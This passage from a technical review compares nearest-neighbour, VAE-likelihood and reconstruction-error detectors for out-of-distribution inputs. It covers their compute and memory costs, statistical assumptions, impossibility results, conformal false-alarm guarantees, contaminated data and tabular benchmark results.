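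Memory use rose much more than computing time. The MNIST bank is eleven times the size of the model, even though Lindner and colleagues store each number in the bank in two bytes. The Mahalanobis detector added only 2.5 MB on the same data.

*SubspaceAD* (2026) times the scoring step on an NVIDIA H100, separately from the network that supplies the features. Its own score, the error when a PCA subspace reconstructs the features of image patches, took about 74 milliseconds per image to compute. A nearest-neighbour detector with a bank of features from only a few images took about 80 milliseconds. Adding reference images would increase the nearest-neighbour time but not the PCA time.

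### Detectors for vehicles and small boards

A detector in an autonomous vehicle has limited time to process each frame. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector for a simulated car whose camera delivers 13 frames a second, which leaves 77 milliseconds for each. The detector is a VAE trained with extra weight on the KL term. At run time it runs without the decoder and computes the KL term for only a few selected dimensions of the latent code. A statistical test then compares the result with those from calibration images and accumulates the evidence over the last 20 frames.

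On one processor core, the detector took 74 milliseconds with 5 selected numbers and about 400 with all 30. Reconstruction error from a VAE took 53 milliseconds, even though it also has to run a decoder. The detector's statistical test appears to account for the difference. For one of the networks, Ramakrishna and colleagues report 75 milliseconds with 5 numbers and 379 with all 30, or about 12 milliseconds for each additional number. At that rate, the encoder and everything else take only about 15 milliseconds. The formulas above count only the networks, which took up the smaller part of this detector's running time.

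The delay before an alarm was much longer than the computing time. The detector raised an alarm on average 12.6 frames, or about one second, after conditions changed, because the test has to accumulate evidence first. The VAE with reconstruction error had a similar delay.

Ramakrishna and colleagues measured 2.49 GB of memory for their detector and 3.6 GB for the reconstruction VAE. The networks themselves must be much smaller, since Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, give the size of the same architecture as 67 MB, for about 17 million weights. The larger figures presumably include the software libraries and working memory of the whole program. Ramakrishna and colleagues also project that 38 reconstruction VAEs, one for each label in a driving dataset, would need 136.8 GB. If most of the 3.6 GB is overhead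 that the networks could share, this projection is far too high.

Bansal and colleagues compress the detector for a Jetson Nano, a small board with 2 GB of memory, on a robot car that has to recognise unfamiliar lighting. The full ImageNet bank would not fit on such a board, but a 1% sample would. Bansal and colleagues used three techniques:

- Quantisation stores weights in one byte instead of four. It reduced the model from 67 MB to about 18 MB. A pass took 56 milliseconds when the scaling factors were fixed in advance and 90 when the program computed them for each input.
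- Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. AUROC dropped sharply beyond about 50%, although the reconstruction loss stayed flat up to about 60%.
- Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the original. Removing one fully connected layer left 7 million weights and 27 MB. Removing a convolutional layer as well as its counterpart in the decoder left 400,000 weights and 1.6 MB, but with a lower AUROC than the 7-million-weight network.

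The original detector had an AUROC of 0.852, and one quantised version did slightly better. Compression usually made the VAE a worse model of the images without a corresponding loss in detection. Bansal and colleagues explain that detection still works as long as the KL term rises by similar amounts for ordinary and OOD inputs. They report a 38% cut in running time for this detector, with a 1% loss in AUROC. However, 38% is exactly the difference between the slower and faster quantised versions, and they list no time for the uncompressed network, so the saving over the original is unclear.

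Compressing a second detector, which runs two VAE encoders on the motion between frames, cut its running time by 20% on the board's graphics processor and 28% on the main processor, with AUROC within 5% of the original. The compression procedure tests each compressed version on some OOD examples, which the original detector did not need.

### Training and new normal data

Building a feature bank takes one pass over the training set. At 7.04 milliseconds per image, the ImageNet bank would take about two and a half hours, and no training is needed if a suitable classifier already exists. However, the best results of Sun and colleagues needed a special classifier, which they trained for 700 passes through ImageNet.

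A VAE always needs its own training. Xiao and colleagues trained theirs for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, or about 7 million billion multiply-adds if a training step takes three times as many as a forward pass. Computing the CIFAR-10 bank with a ResNet-18 takes roughly 1/250 as many. Searching for good settings can take more computation than a single training run. Ramakrishna and colleagues spent 14 hours choosing the code length and the weight of the KL term with an efficient search method, on a desktop with four NVIDIA Titan Xp cards. Trying every combination took seven and a half days and led to the same choice.

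Suppose a factory changes its lighting, and the new images should count as normal. With a feature bank, the user computes the new images' vectors and adds them to the bank, which takes 8 KB per image for ResNet-50. The user can delete outdated examples just as easily. With a Gaussian summary, the user updates the means and covariance from running totals, without needing the old vectors, and then inverts the covariance matrix once. In either case, the user should also reset the threshold.

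Coresets are less convenient because the standard procedure collects all the vectors before selecting any. *Domain-independent detection of known anomalies* (2024) modifies this procedure to select a fixed percentage of the patches from each image as it arrives. The user can then add normal data at any time, and the program never holds all the vectors in memory. On the industrial benchmark, both procedures reached an average AUROC of 98.7%.

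An autoencoder or VAE needs retraining when the definition of normal expands to include new images. Training on the new images alone may worsen its reconstruction of the old ones, so in practice the user needs both sets. Denouden and colleagues saw an advantage in being able to discard the VAE's training data, but this holds only while the definition of normal stays the same. A feature bank also requires the original images if the classifier changes, because vectors from the old network are useless with the new one and the bank has to be rebuilt.

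## The statistical assumptions behind each score

Denouden and colleagues objected that a VAE requires assumptions about the generating distribution. A detector also requires assumptions about the representation in which it measures an input, where OOD inputs lie, and how the data used to set the threshold relate to the data on which it is used.

| Assumption about | Nearest-neighbour distance | VAE likelihood | Reconstruction error |
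|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the in-distribution data | No fixed family, but enough examples near every ordinary input | The prior and decoder distribution can fit the data | The data lie near a surface that the decoder can reproduce |
| Representation | Distance between feature vectors reflects real difference | Density over pixel values reflects how normal an image is | Pixel error reflects how normal an image is |
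| OOD inputs | Far from the stored vectors | Where the model's density is low | Away from the decoder's surface |
| Threshold data | Same source as ordinary inputs in use | Same | Same |

### Two clusters with a gap between them

Suppose an encoder reduces each input to a single number, its code. The 1,000 training codes form two clusters, 500 around −2 and 500 around +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A new input gets the code 0, far from all the training codes.

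| Score | Code at 2 | Code at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian | 1.0 | 0 |
| Log-density under a standard normal prior | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| Distance to the 10th nearest neighbour | 0.001 | 1.9 |

The new code is at 0, where both the fitted Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 2) and the standard normal prior have their highest density, so both rate it as the most normal code possible. The KL term, which the car detector of Ramakrishna and colleagues uses as its score, would also be 2 nats lower at 0 than at either cluster if the encoder's standard deviation were the same. Only the nearest-neighbour distance flags the input.

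In a trained VAE, the clusters would probably lie nearer −1 and +1. The decoder can undo any rescaling of the codes, so their scale depends on the average KL term, which is lowest when the codes' mean square, including the encoder's variance, is 1. The code 0 would still have the highest prior density.

Reconstruction error can be low or high for an input that lies between clusters of training data, depending on the decoder. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and the training inputs cluster near (−2, 0) and (+2, 0). The encoder keeps the first number as the code $z$, and the decoder returns $z$ and a guess $h(z)$ at the second. The second number is 0 in all the training data, so training fixes $h$ only near $z=-2$ and $z=+2$. A linear decoder has $h(0)=0$ and reproduces the new input (0, 0) perfectly. A decoder that curves between the clusters so that $h(0)=1$ can fit the training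 data equally well, but its mean squared error on (0, 0) is 0.5.

If the clusters are labelled, the single Gaussian's error is easy to correct by fitting a separate Gaussian to each cluster, which puts the code 0 forty standard deviations from both means. A two-sided threshold on the KL term would also work here, because the term is unusually low at 0.

Sun and colleagues list being "distributional assumption free" as the first advantage of nearest-neighbour distance. They used the Henze–Zirkler test to check whether the features of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, as the Gaussian score assumes, and it rejected normality at the 5% level every time. This is only a modest argument against the Gaussian score. With thousands of vectors, such a test also rejects normality when the departures are too small to matter for detection, and Rozumnyi and colleagues found the Gaussian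 distance more accurate than nearest-neighbour distance once the features were scaled to unit length.

### What the representation has to keep

Nearest-neighbour distance assumes a meaningful way to measure distance, but no particular family of distributions. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector's results should stay the same after any continuous invertible change of coordinates, because the new coordinates describe the same objects. Neither density scores nor nearest-neighbour distance meets this requirement.

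One of Le Lan and Dinh's constructions replaces each number with its cumulative probability, the share of the distribution below it. Applied to the two clusters, it spreads the left cluster evenly from 0 to 0.5 and the right one from 0.5 to 1. This closes the gap between them and moves the test code from 0 to 0.5. Its 10th neighbour is now about 0.005 away, the same as for an ordinary code, so the detector no longer flags the input, even though the change in principle loses no information. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anomaly detection needs explicit prior knowledge. For a nearest-neighbour detector, much of that knowledge is in the choice of features.

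Classifier features may lack the information the detector needs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The network could learn its task without features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

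For networks trained on ImageNet, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and OOD images, which no real detector could do. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the harder OOD datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, but this is too strong, since a nonlinear rule such as nearest-neighbour distance could in principle separate groups that a linear one cannot. In a more informative experiment, they kept only the feature directions that best revealed a given OOD dataset. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that suited one dataset made detection worse on others, so in-distribution data alone are not enough to choose which directions to keep.

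The problem is worse when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured how many directions the features of such classifiers really use. Their measure is the effective rank,

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over $r$ directions, the effective rank is $r$. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but the effective rank was 8.1 on a satellite dataset and 5.2 on a set of colon tissue images. On six of eight datasets it was close to the number of training classes. What all the training images share, such as the look of a stained slide, does not help to tell the classes apart, so training gives the network little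 reason to represent it. An image from a completely different domain may then differ from the training data mainly in directions that the network has suppressed.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how much the nearest-neighbour scores of ordinary and OOD inputs can differ in this situation. If both groups vary little outside the class directions and look alike within them, the two distributions of scores must be close. This does not by itself imply poor detection. If every ordinary input scored 0.01 and every OOD input 0.02, the distributions would be very close, but the AUROC would be 1. Yang and colleagues present the bound as a diagnosis, not a sharp limit. In 38 of 40 tests on ordinarily trained networks, they found that OOD features had more energy outside the main directions, so there is still a signal, though a faint one.

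The proposed remedy trains the classifier to do its usual task and also to imitate the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. This lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance on images from other domains by an average of 12.87 points. DINOv2's own features worked well on images from other domains (an FPR95 of 1.09%) but poorly on unseen classes from the same domain (81.21%).

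A low effective rank does have one advantage, because density is easier to estimate in fewer dimensions. In the error bound that Sun and colleagues use, the term $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$ stays close to 1 when there are hundreds of features. If the CIFAR-10 features varied in only ten directions and the exponent were 1/10, the term would fall to 0.5 with the existing 50,000 images and $k=50$. *Kernel Integrated $R^2$* (2026) proves that a different nearest-neighbour estimator, which measures statistical dependence, converges at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data instead of the number of coordinates. Nearest-neighbour distance thus works best when the features occupy few dimensions and those dimensions still show what is unusual about an OOD input.

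### Where OOD inputs are supposed to lie

Sun and colleagues support their method with a theorem that relates it to the Bayes classifier, the best possible rule when all the distributions are known. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD inputs and $p_{\text{in}}$ the density of ordinary feature vectors. The theorem supposes that OOD vectors have a constant density $c_0$ wherever $p_{\text{in}}$ is below some level, and never occur elsewhere. In the region where both can occur, the probability that a vector $z$ is ordinary is

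$$P(\text{ordinary}\mid z)=\frac{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)+\pi c_0}.$$

This probability rises with $p_{\text{in}}(z)$, so accepting $z$ when it is at least $\beta$ means accepting every vector whose density exceeds a cut-off. Replacing $p_{\text{in}}$ with the nearest-neighbour estimate $k/(c\,n\,r_k^{m-1})$ turns this into a cut-off on distance:

$$r_k(z)\le\left(\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\pi)\,k}{\beta\,\pi\,c_0\,c\,n}\right)^{1/(m-1)}.$$

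A threshold on the nearest-neighbour distance gives the same decisions as the Bayes classifier with estimated densities. This result depends mainly on the assumption that OOD data have constant density. Under that assumption, the best rule depends only on the density of ordinary data, so any other accurate estimate of that density, including one from a VAE fitted to the same features, would justify a similar theorem. Sun and colleagues chose the assumption to reflect ignorance about OOD data, but real OOD inputs may not be spread evenly.

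In the two-cluster example, suppose a fault produces many codes very close to 1.9. This value is two standard deviations from the centre of the right cluster, while 2.15 is three. If the fault is common enough, the best rule flags 1.9 and accepts 2.15. A nearest-neighbour detector, like any detector based on the density of ordinary data, would instead rank 2.15 as more anomalous than 1.9.

A more accurate model of the ordinary data does not necessarily detect OOD inputs better. Zhang and colleagues took a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution, and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. With celebrity faces as OOD data, the first model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.96 and the second's had 0.98. The second model's errors happened to lower the likelihood of the faces more than that of ordinary samples.

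### Why no score detects every outlier

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every score fails completely against some OOD distribution. Take any score $s$ and any in-distribution $P$. Many inputs usually share the same score, since an image has thousands of numbers and the score is only one. Now construct a new distribution $Q$ in two steps:

1. Draw a score value with the same probabilities as under $P$.
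2. Among the inputs that have this score, draw one with different probabilities from those of $P$, favouring some inputs over others.

$Q$ differs from $P$, but its scores have the same distribution as those of $P$. At every threshold the detector flags the same share of inputs from each, so its AUROC is 0.5. The construction fails only if almost every score value corresponds to exactly one input.

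In their example, $P$ is a standard normal distribution in the plane, so its density depends only on the distance from the origin. Moving every point to the diagonal line while keeping its distance from the origin leaves the distribution of densities under $P$ unchanged. The difference would be obvious in a plot, but a detector that uses only one log-likelihood at a time can do no better than chance. The two-sided typicality test also fails, because it uses the same log-likelihood.

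All three detectors have such blind spots. In the two-cluster example, if the clusters mirror each other, a fault that makes every input come from the right-hand cluster would not change the distribution of nearest-neighbour distances or of log-densities under the prior. Reconstruction error cannot detect a change that only moves inputs between points with equal error. Combining the scores does not avoid the problem, because the combined score has blind spots of its own.

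The $Q$ in the proof produces only inputs that $P$ could also have produced, so each one, taken alone, might be ordinary. The proof therefore does not show that a detector must miss images that could never occur in the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues conclude, more practically, that anyone making a claim about a detector has to specify which OOD distributions the claim covers.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility results and then gives conditions under which detection can be learned. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that assuming ordinary and OOD inputs never coincide is not enough to make detection learnable, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many ways of dividing up the remaining space. Detection becomes learnable if a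 gap wider than some known distance $\tau$ separates the two groups.

Their general procedure accepts an input only if no permitted OOD distribution could have produced it. With a gap of $\tau$, this amounts to nearest-neighbour detection with $k=1$ and a threshold of $\tau$, because an input farther than $\tau$ from every training example might be OOD and any other input cannot be. The rule never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the ordinary region. If that region has a bounded diameter, a fixed number of examples is enough for any desired accuracy, though the number needed to cover a region grows exponentially with its dimension. This justifies nearest-neighbour distance more strongly than the theorem of Sun and colleagues does, since it allows OOD inputs to be distributed in any way beyond the gap. But the user has to know $\tau$, and the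 gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance, which is not the case for the classifier that had never learned to tell dogs from cats.

### A false-alarm rate without a model of the data

One guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, obtain it by comparing a new input's score with those of $N$ calibration inputs that took no part in fitting the detector. If high scores mark unusual inputs, the conformal p-value of an input $x$ is

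$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{N+1},$$

where # counts the calibration inputs that score at least as high as $x$. The detector flags $x$ if $p(x)$ is at most the chosen false-alarm rate.

With 999 calibration scores and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags $x$ if the score of $x$ is higher than the 50th-highest calibration score. The only assumption is that the 999 calibration inputs and the new ordinary input are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the detector flags the new input with a probability of exactly 5%, or less if scores can tie. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

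With few calibration scores, the rate can fall well below the target. According to *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025), for $N$ continuous calibration scores the rate is at least the target rounded down to a multiple of $1/(N+1)$. With 30 scores and a target of 5%, the minimum is 1/31, or about 3.2%.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, stress that a user has only one. For a fixed set of 999 scores, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 50 and 950. It lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and exceeds 5% for nearly half. Novello and colleagues checked the theory with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house numbers each,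 and the spread of false-alarm rates closely matched the predicted distribution. (Their printed formula for the p-value has its inequality the wrong way round, and would give the strangest inputs the largest p-values.)

A stricter threshold protects against an unlucky calibration set. If the detector flags only inputs that score above the 41st-highest calibration score instead of the 50th, the chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% falls below 10%. Bates and colleagues construct p-values with this type of guarantee for all thresholds at once, which somewhat reduces detection.

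The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector catches any OOD inputs. A random score satisfies it with 5% false alarms, but catches only 5% of OOD inputs. A VAE that assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs also has a 5% false-alarm rate, yet accepts nearly all the house numbers. In the two-cluster example, a conformal threshold on the Mahalanobis distance would still accept the code 0.

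Detecting rare outliers also requires many calibration scores, because the smallest possible p-value is $1/(N+1)$. With 999 scores, that is 0.1%. If one input in a thousand is OOD and the detector flags only inputs with this smallest p-value, about half of its alarms are false even if it catches every OOD input.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that when a batch of inputs is tested, their p-values depend on each other because they all use the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence can raise the false-alarm rate of Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any outliers. When both sets are large and there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 20.5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits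 the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, remains valid on average.

In practice, exchangeability often fails. If the lighting changes after calibration, ordinary images may score higher than before, and the false-alarm rate can rise with no guaranteed limit. Successive frames from a moving camera are similar, so 999 frames from one drive provide much less information about the next drive than 999 independent images would. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats a robot's entire trajectory as one calibration example because each step depends on earlier ones. The guarantee applies to new trajectories from the same source, but collecting enough trajectories takes much longer than collecting single frames. The detector of Bansal and colleagues smooths its conformal scores over successive frames, which reduces isolated alarms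 but does not make the frames exchangeable.

### Outliers hidden in the training data

So far the training data have contained only ordinary inputs. Nobody may have checked them all, and hidden outliers affect each detector differently.

If the training set contains outliers, an autoencoder gradually learns to reproduce them. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, found that continued training inevitably lowers these outliers' reconstruction error, which makes similar outliers harder to detect later. They impose a prior on the latent codes, which tends to put anomalies in regions of low likelihood, and reject suspected anomalies during training. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) instead cleans the dataset before training any detector, by tracking how the similarity between each example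 and its reconstruction changes in the earliest epochs of a separate autoencoder's training. Both methods can mistake a rare but legitimate kind of input for contamination.

Maximum-likelihood training also makes a VAE accommodate outliers because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it does not allow a model to give zero probability to anything that occurs in the training data. The model can even give outliers a high density. If 1% of the training examples are nearly identical outliers that fill a region a thousandth the size of the one that ordinary data fills, an accurate model gives them about ten times the average density of ordinary data.

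Outliers in the training data shift the mean and inflate the covariance used to compute the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose 95% of one-dimensional codes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 5% lie at 10. The fitted mean is 0.5 and the fitted standard deviation is 2.4, so the distance of a new outlier at 10 falls from 10 to 4. Other outliers in the same direction also become harder to detect, even if they look nothing like those in the training data.

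With nearest-neighbour distance, outliers hidden in the training set affect only the scores of nearby inputs, and they make those inputs look normal only if at least $k$ of the outliers lie close together. *ARES*, which combines reconstruction error with the density of neighbouring codes, gives some evidence on the choice of $k$. With one MNIST digit as the normal class, contaminating 0.5% of the training set lowered the mean AUROC from 97.89% to 95.77% with 10 neighbours, and from 97.85% to 96.08% with 50. With 500 neighbours, the AUROC after contamination was no better, at 95.72%. Some of the drop may come from reconstruction error, because *ARES* also trains its autoencoder on the contaminated data.

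Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that outliers among the calibration inputs usually make the detector flag too few inputs. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration inputs are outliers with the 20 highest scores. At the 5% setting, the threshold is the 50th-highest score, which is only the 30th-highest among ordinary inputs, so the false-alarm rate falls to about 3.1%. At the 1% setting, the threshold is the 10th-highest score, which belongs to an outlier, so the detector misses any new outlier that doesn't score higher.

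Deleting the highest calibration scores automatically is risky, because some belong to ordinary inputs, and removing them pushes the false-alarm rate above its target. Bashari and colleagues suggest checking a limited number by hand, for example the 50 highest, and removing only the confirmed outliers. This works if the score ranks outliers high. The check misses outliers that the score ranks low, as VAE likelihood can, and the false-alarm rate then rises, though only to about 5.1% in the example with 20 outliers.

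## Detection accuracy when the methods run on the same data

A fair comparison of two detection scores uses the same training data, feature network and tuning information for both. Published comparisons rarely meet all three conditions. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector may use features from a large pretrained network, while the autoencoder it is compared with starts from raw pixels and random weights. Tabular datasets avoid this mismatch because every detector starts from the same columns of numbers.

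### Fifty tables of measurements

Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, ran 33 detectors on 52 numerical datasets and dropped two datasets on which nearly every detector was close to chance. They fitted and scored each detector on the same rows, including the anomalies. They ran each detector with several settings and averaged its AUROCs, without tuning. For nearest neighbours, $k$ ranged from 5 to 29. The autoencoders and VAEs had one to three encoder layers, each between a fifth and a half as wide as the layer before.

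The table gives mean AUROCs, with each detector's rank out of 33 in brackets. The extended isolation forest, which came first overall, splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after few splits.

| Detector | All 50 datasets | 17 "local" datasets | 32 "global" datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the $k$-th neighbour | 0.745 (5) | 0.722 (2) | 0.770 (17) |
| Mean distance to $k$ neighbours | 0.741 (8) | 0.737 (1) | 0.755 (19) |
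| Autoencoder | 0.719 (14) | 0.565 (23) | 0.812 (8) |
| β-VAE | 0.711 (17) | 0.539 (28) | 0.813 (7) |
| VAE | 0.704 (18) | 0.585 (19) | 0.778 (16) |
| Extended isolation forest | 0.770 (1) | 0.646 (14) | 0.849 (1) |

Across all the datasets, nearest neighbours score only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the autoencoder, and no detector was significantly better than the autoencoder. The table contains no likelihood score. Bouman and colleagues cite An and Cho for the VAE, but they used the PyOD software library, which scores a VAE by its reconstruction error.

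The right-hand columns show a much larger difference. Local anomalies lie where the data are sparser than in nearby regions, and global ones lie where the data are sparse overall. On the local datasets, nearest neighbours came first and were significantly better than the autoencoder and both VAEs. On a dataset of letter shapes, for instance, mean neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.85, the VAE 0.63 and the autoencoder 0.55. This is probably because, as in the two-cluster example of the previous section, an anomaly in a gap between groups of normal data can still lie on the surface that the decoder reproduces.

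However, Bouman and colleagues identified the "local" datasets by clustering all the datasets according to how well each detector had done on them, not by inspecting the anomalies. The "local" group therefore consists of datasets that suit neighbour-based detectors, and some of the gap results from this selection. The grouping also doesn't help a user who has no labelled anomalies, because it requires AUROCs, which can't be calculated without labels.

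### Repeated rows

The autoencoder's lead on the global datasets comes largely from http and musk. On http, a set of 567,498 network connections that includes 2,211 attacks, the autoencoder and the VAE both reached an AUROC of 1.00, while nearest neighbours reached 0.15. On musk, a chemical dataset, the autoencoder again scored 1.00 and the $k$-th neighbour distance scored 0.63. On the remaining global datasets, the autoencoder and the $k$-th neighbour distance both average about 0.80.

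Duplicate rows explain the result on http. In the preprint of the study, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023) removed repeated rows from every dataset, which left only 72 distinct attacks in http. Each attack therefore occurs about 31 times on average in the full data. Most copies have enough identical neighbours for the distance to be zero even at a fairly large $k$, and zero is the most normal score possible. Duplicates affect an autoencoder less, because the 2,211 attack rows in half a million have little influence on its training.

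In the preprint, the $k$-th neighbour distance averaged 0.769 and came second of 32 detectors. The autoencoder averaged 0.720, almost the same as in the final version. The two versions also differ in some datasets and settings, so the duplicates may not explain the whole change. Even so, a decision about data cleaning seems to have changed the nearest-neighbour average by about as much as the method's final lead over the autoencoder.

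For OOD detection, the preprint is probably the better guide. A detector fitted only to in-distribution data has no attacks in its feature bank, so repeated attacks cannot make each other look normal. If nobody has checked the training data, this could still happen, as it did on http.

*ADBench*, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, has a similar problem. It duplicates rows in its twelve smallest datasets before splitting them into training and test data. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) points out that most test rows in these datasets therefore have an identical copy in the training set. If a dataset of 80 rows grows to 1,000, each row has about twelve copies, and about nine of them are in the 70% used for training. With $k=5$, nearly every test row then gets a distance of zero, whether it is normal or not.

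### ADBench and the studies built on it

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 datasets with default settings. No detector was statistically better than the rest. The benchmark included nearest neighbours but not autoencoders or VAEs, so it cannot rank the three methods on its own.

Han and colleagues' benchmark provides cleaner evidence about types of anomaly because it includes artificial ones. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the normal rows of a dataset, then generated local anomalies by sampling from the mixture with its covariances multiplied by five. They generated global anomalies by sampling uniformly from a box slightly larger than the data. Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of the 14 detectors on global anomalies. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, was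 the best on local ones. On real data, however, Bouman and colleagues found that plain neighbour distance beat the local outlier factor on "local" datasets, so the two studies evidently use somewhat different definitions of "local".

*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) adds a VAE, again scored by reconstruction error, to the comparison on the 57 datasets. In the setting closest to OOD detection, each detector was trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the other half and all the anomalies. The paper's own method, a neural network that estimates how much noise separates an input from the normal data, had a higher average AUROC than every competitor except nearest neighbours, so nearest neighbours also beat the VAE. The new method is close to a nearest-neighbour detector, since its version without a neural network ranks inputs by their average squared distance to the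 $k$ nearest training examples.

This comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the score. Ten of the datasets consist of images and texts that a pretrained network has turned into vectors, and both detectors receive those vectors. But nearest-neighbour search uses the vectors directly, while the VAE has to learn another network on top of them. A badly trained VAE would do worse for reasons unrelated to its score.

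The 2026 results suggest that this happens to autoencoders. In *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026), nearest neighbours average 0.766 and the autoencoder 0.702. Yet their mean ranks across the datasets are almost equal, at 14.35 and 14.50, which suggests that a few very poor results pull the autoencoder's average down. The table compares its results with those of Bouman and colleagues on four datasets that both studies use:

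| Dataset | Detector | *Calibrating* (2026) | Bouman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annthyroid | Autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Annthyroid | Nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Breastw | Autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Breastw | Nearest neighbours | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Cardio | Autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Cardio | Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Arrhythmia | Autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Arrhythmia | Nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.80 |

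The order of the two detectors differs between the studies on every dataset except Arrhythmia, though the differences on Breastw are tiny. The autoencoder's AUROC differs by 0.36 between the studies on Cardio, and the nearest-neighbour detector's differs by 0.23 on Annthyroid. The studies probably prepared the data differently, which can affect both detectors. The autoencoder also has layers, widths, learning rates and stopping times to choose, and poor choices can easily make it look inaccurate, whereas nearest-neighbour search has little to choose besides $k$ and the scaling of the features.

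Nearest neighbours remain a strong baseline, but their position depends on the company and the measure:

- In a comparison in *TaskBridge* (2026), the two highest average AUROCs, 0.770 and 0.763, belong to nearest-neighbour detectors. Standard nearest neighbours, in second place, were among the top three on only 18.6% of the datasets, which puts them eighth on that measure. They are seldom the best detector but also seldom a bad one.
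- *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) places them seventh of 17 on ADBench's 47 tabular datasets, with a mean AUROC of 0.729. An isolation forest scored 0.762. No autoencoder or VAE took part.
- *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports averages over 20 runs on records of a bank's marketing calls. The autoencoder scored 0.731, the VAE 0.685 and the local outlier factor 0.659. Plain neighbour distance is missing from the results.

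The last of these papers also reports an AUROC of 0.993 for an autoencoder on denial-of-service attacks in NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of the KDD Cup data. An and Cho's autoencoder had reached 0.727 on the same type of attack in the original data. Both the data and the training differ, so we can't tell from the two figures which change mattered. But the gap between them shows that a single published AUROC is weak evidence of how well reconstruction error works in general.

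Tuning can also bias such comparisons. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* gives each model one setting for all datasets, chosen to maximise its average AUROC on the tabular datasets themselves. That choice uses the labels of the test anomalies and most helps the models that are most sensitive to their settings, which favours neural networks over nearest neighbours. Averaging over settings, as Bouman and colleagues did, has the opposite bias, because the average includes poor settings that a user with some experience would avoid.

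### Plain, variational and adversarial autoencoders

Schneider, Antensteiner and colleagues (2022), in *Autoencoders*, varied the training but always used mean squared reconstruction error as the score. They built a plain autoencoder, a VAE and an adversarial autoencoder with identical encoders and decoders, and trained all three for the same number of passes with the same learning rate. Like a VAE, an adversarial autoencoder pushes its codes towards a prior, but it uses a second network trained to distinguish the codes from samples of the prior.

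The normal class was the digit 1 on MNIST and dogs on CIFAR-10, with each of the other nine classes as anomalies in turn. The AUROCs below are averages over those nine, calculated from the published results. (The published tables label the VAE's columns as a second plain autoencoder.)

| | Plain | Variational | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mean AUROC | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10, mean AUROC | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.608 |
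| MNIST, training time | 17 minutes | 18 minutes | 29 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, training time | 25 hours | 28 hours | 29 hours |

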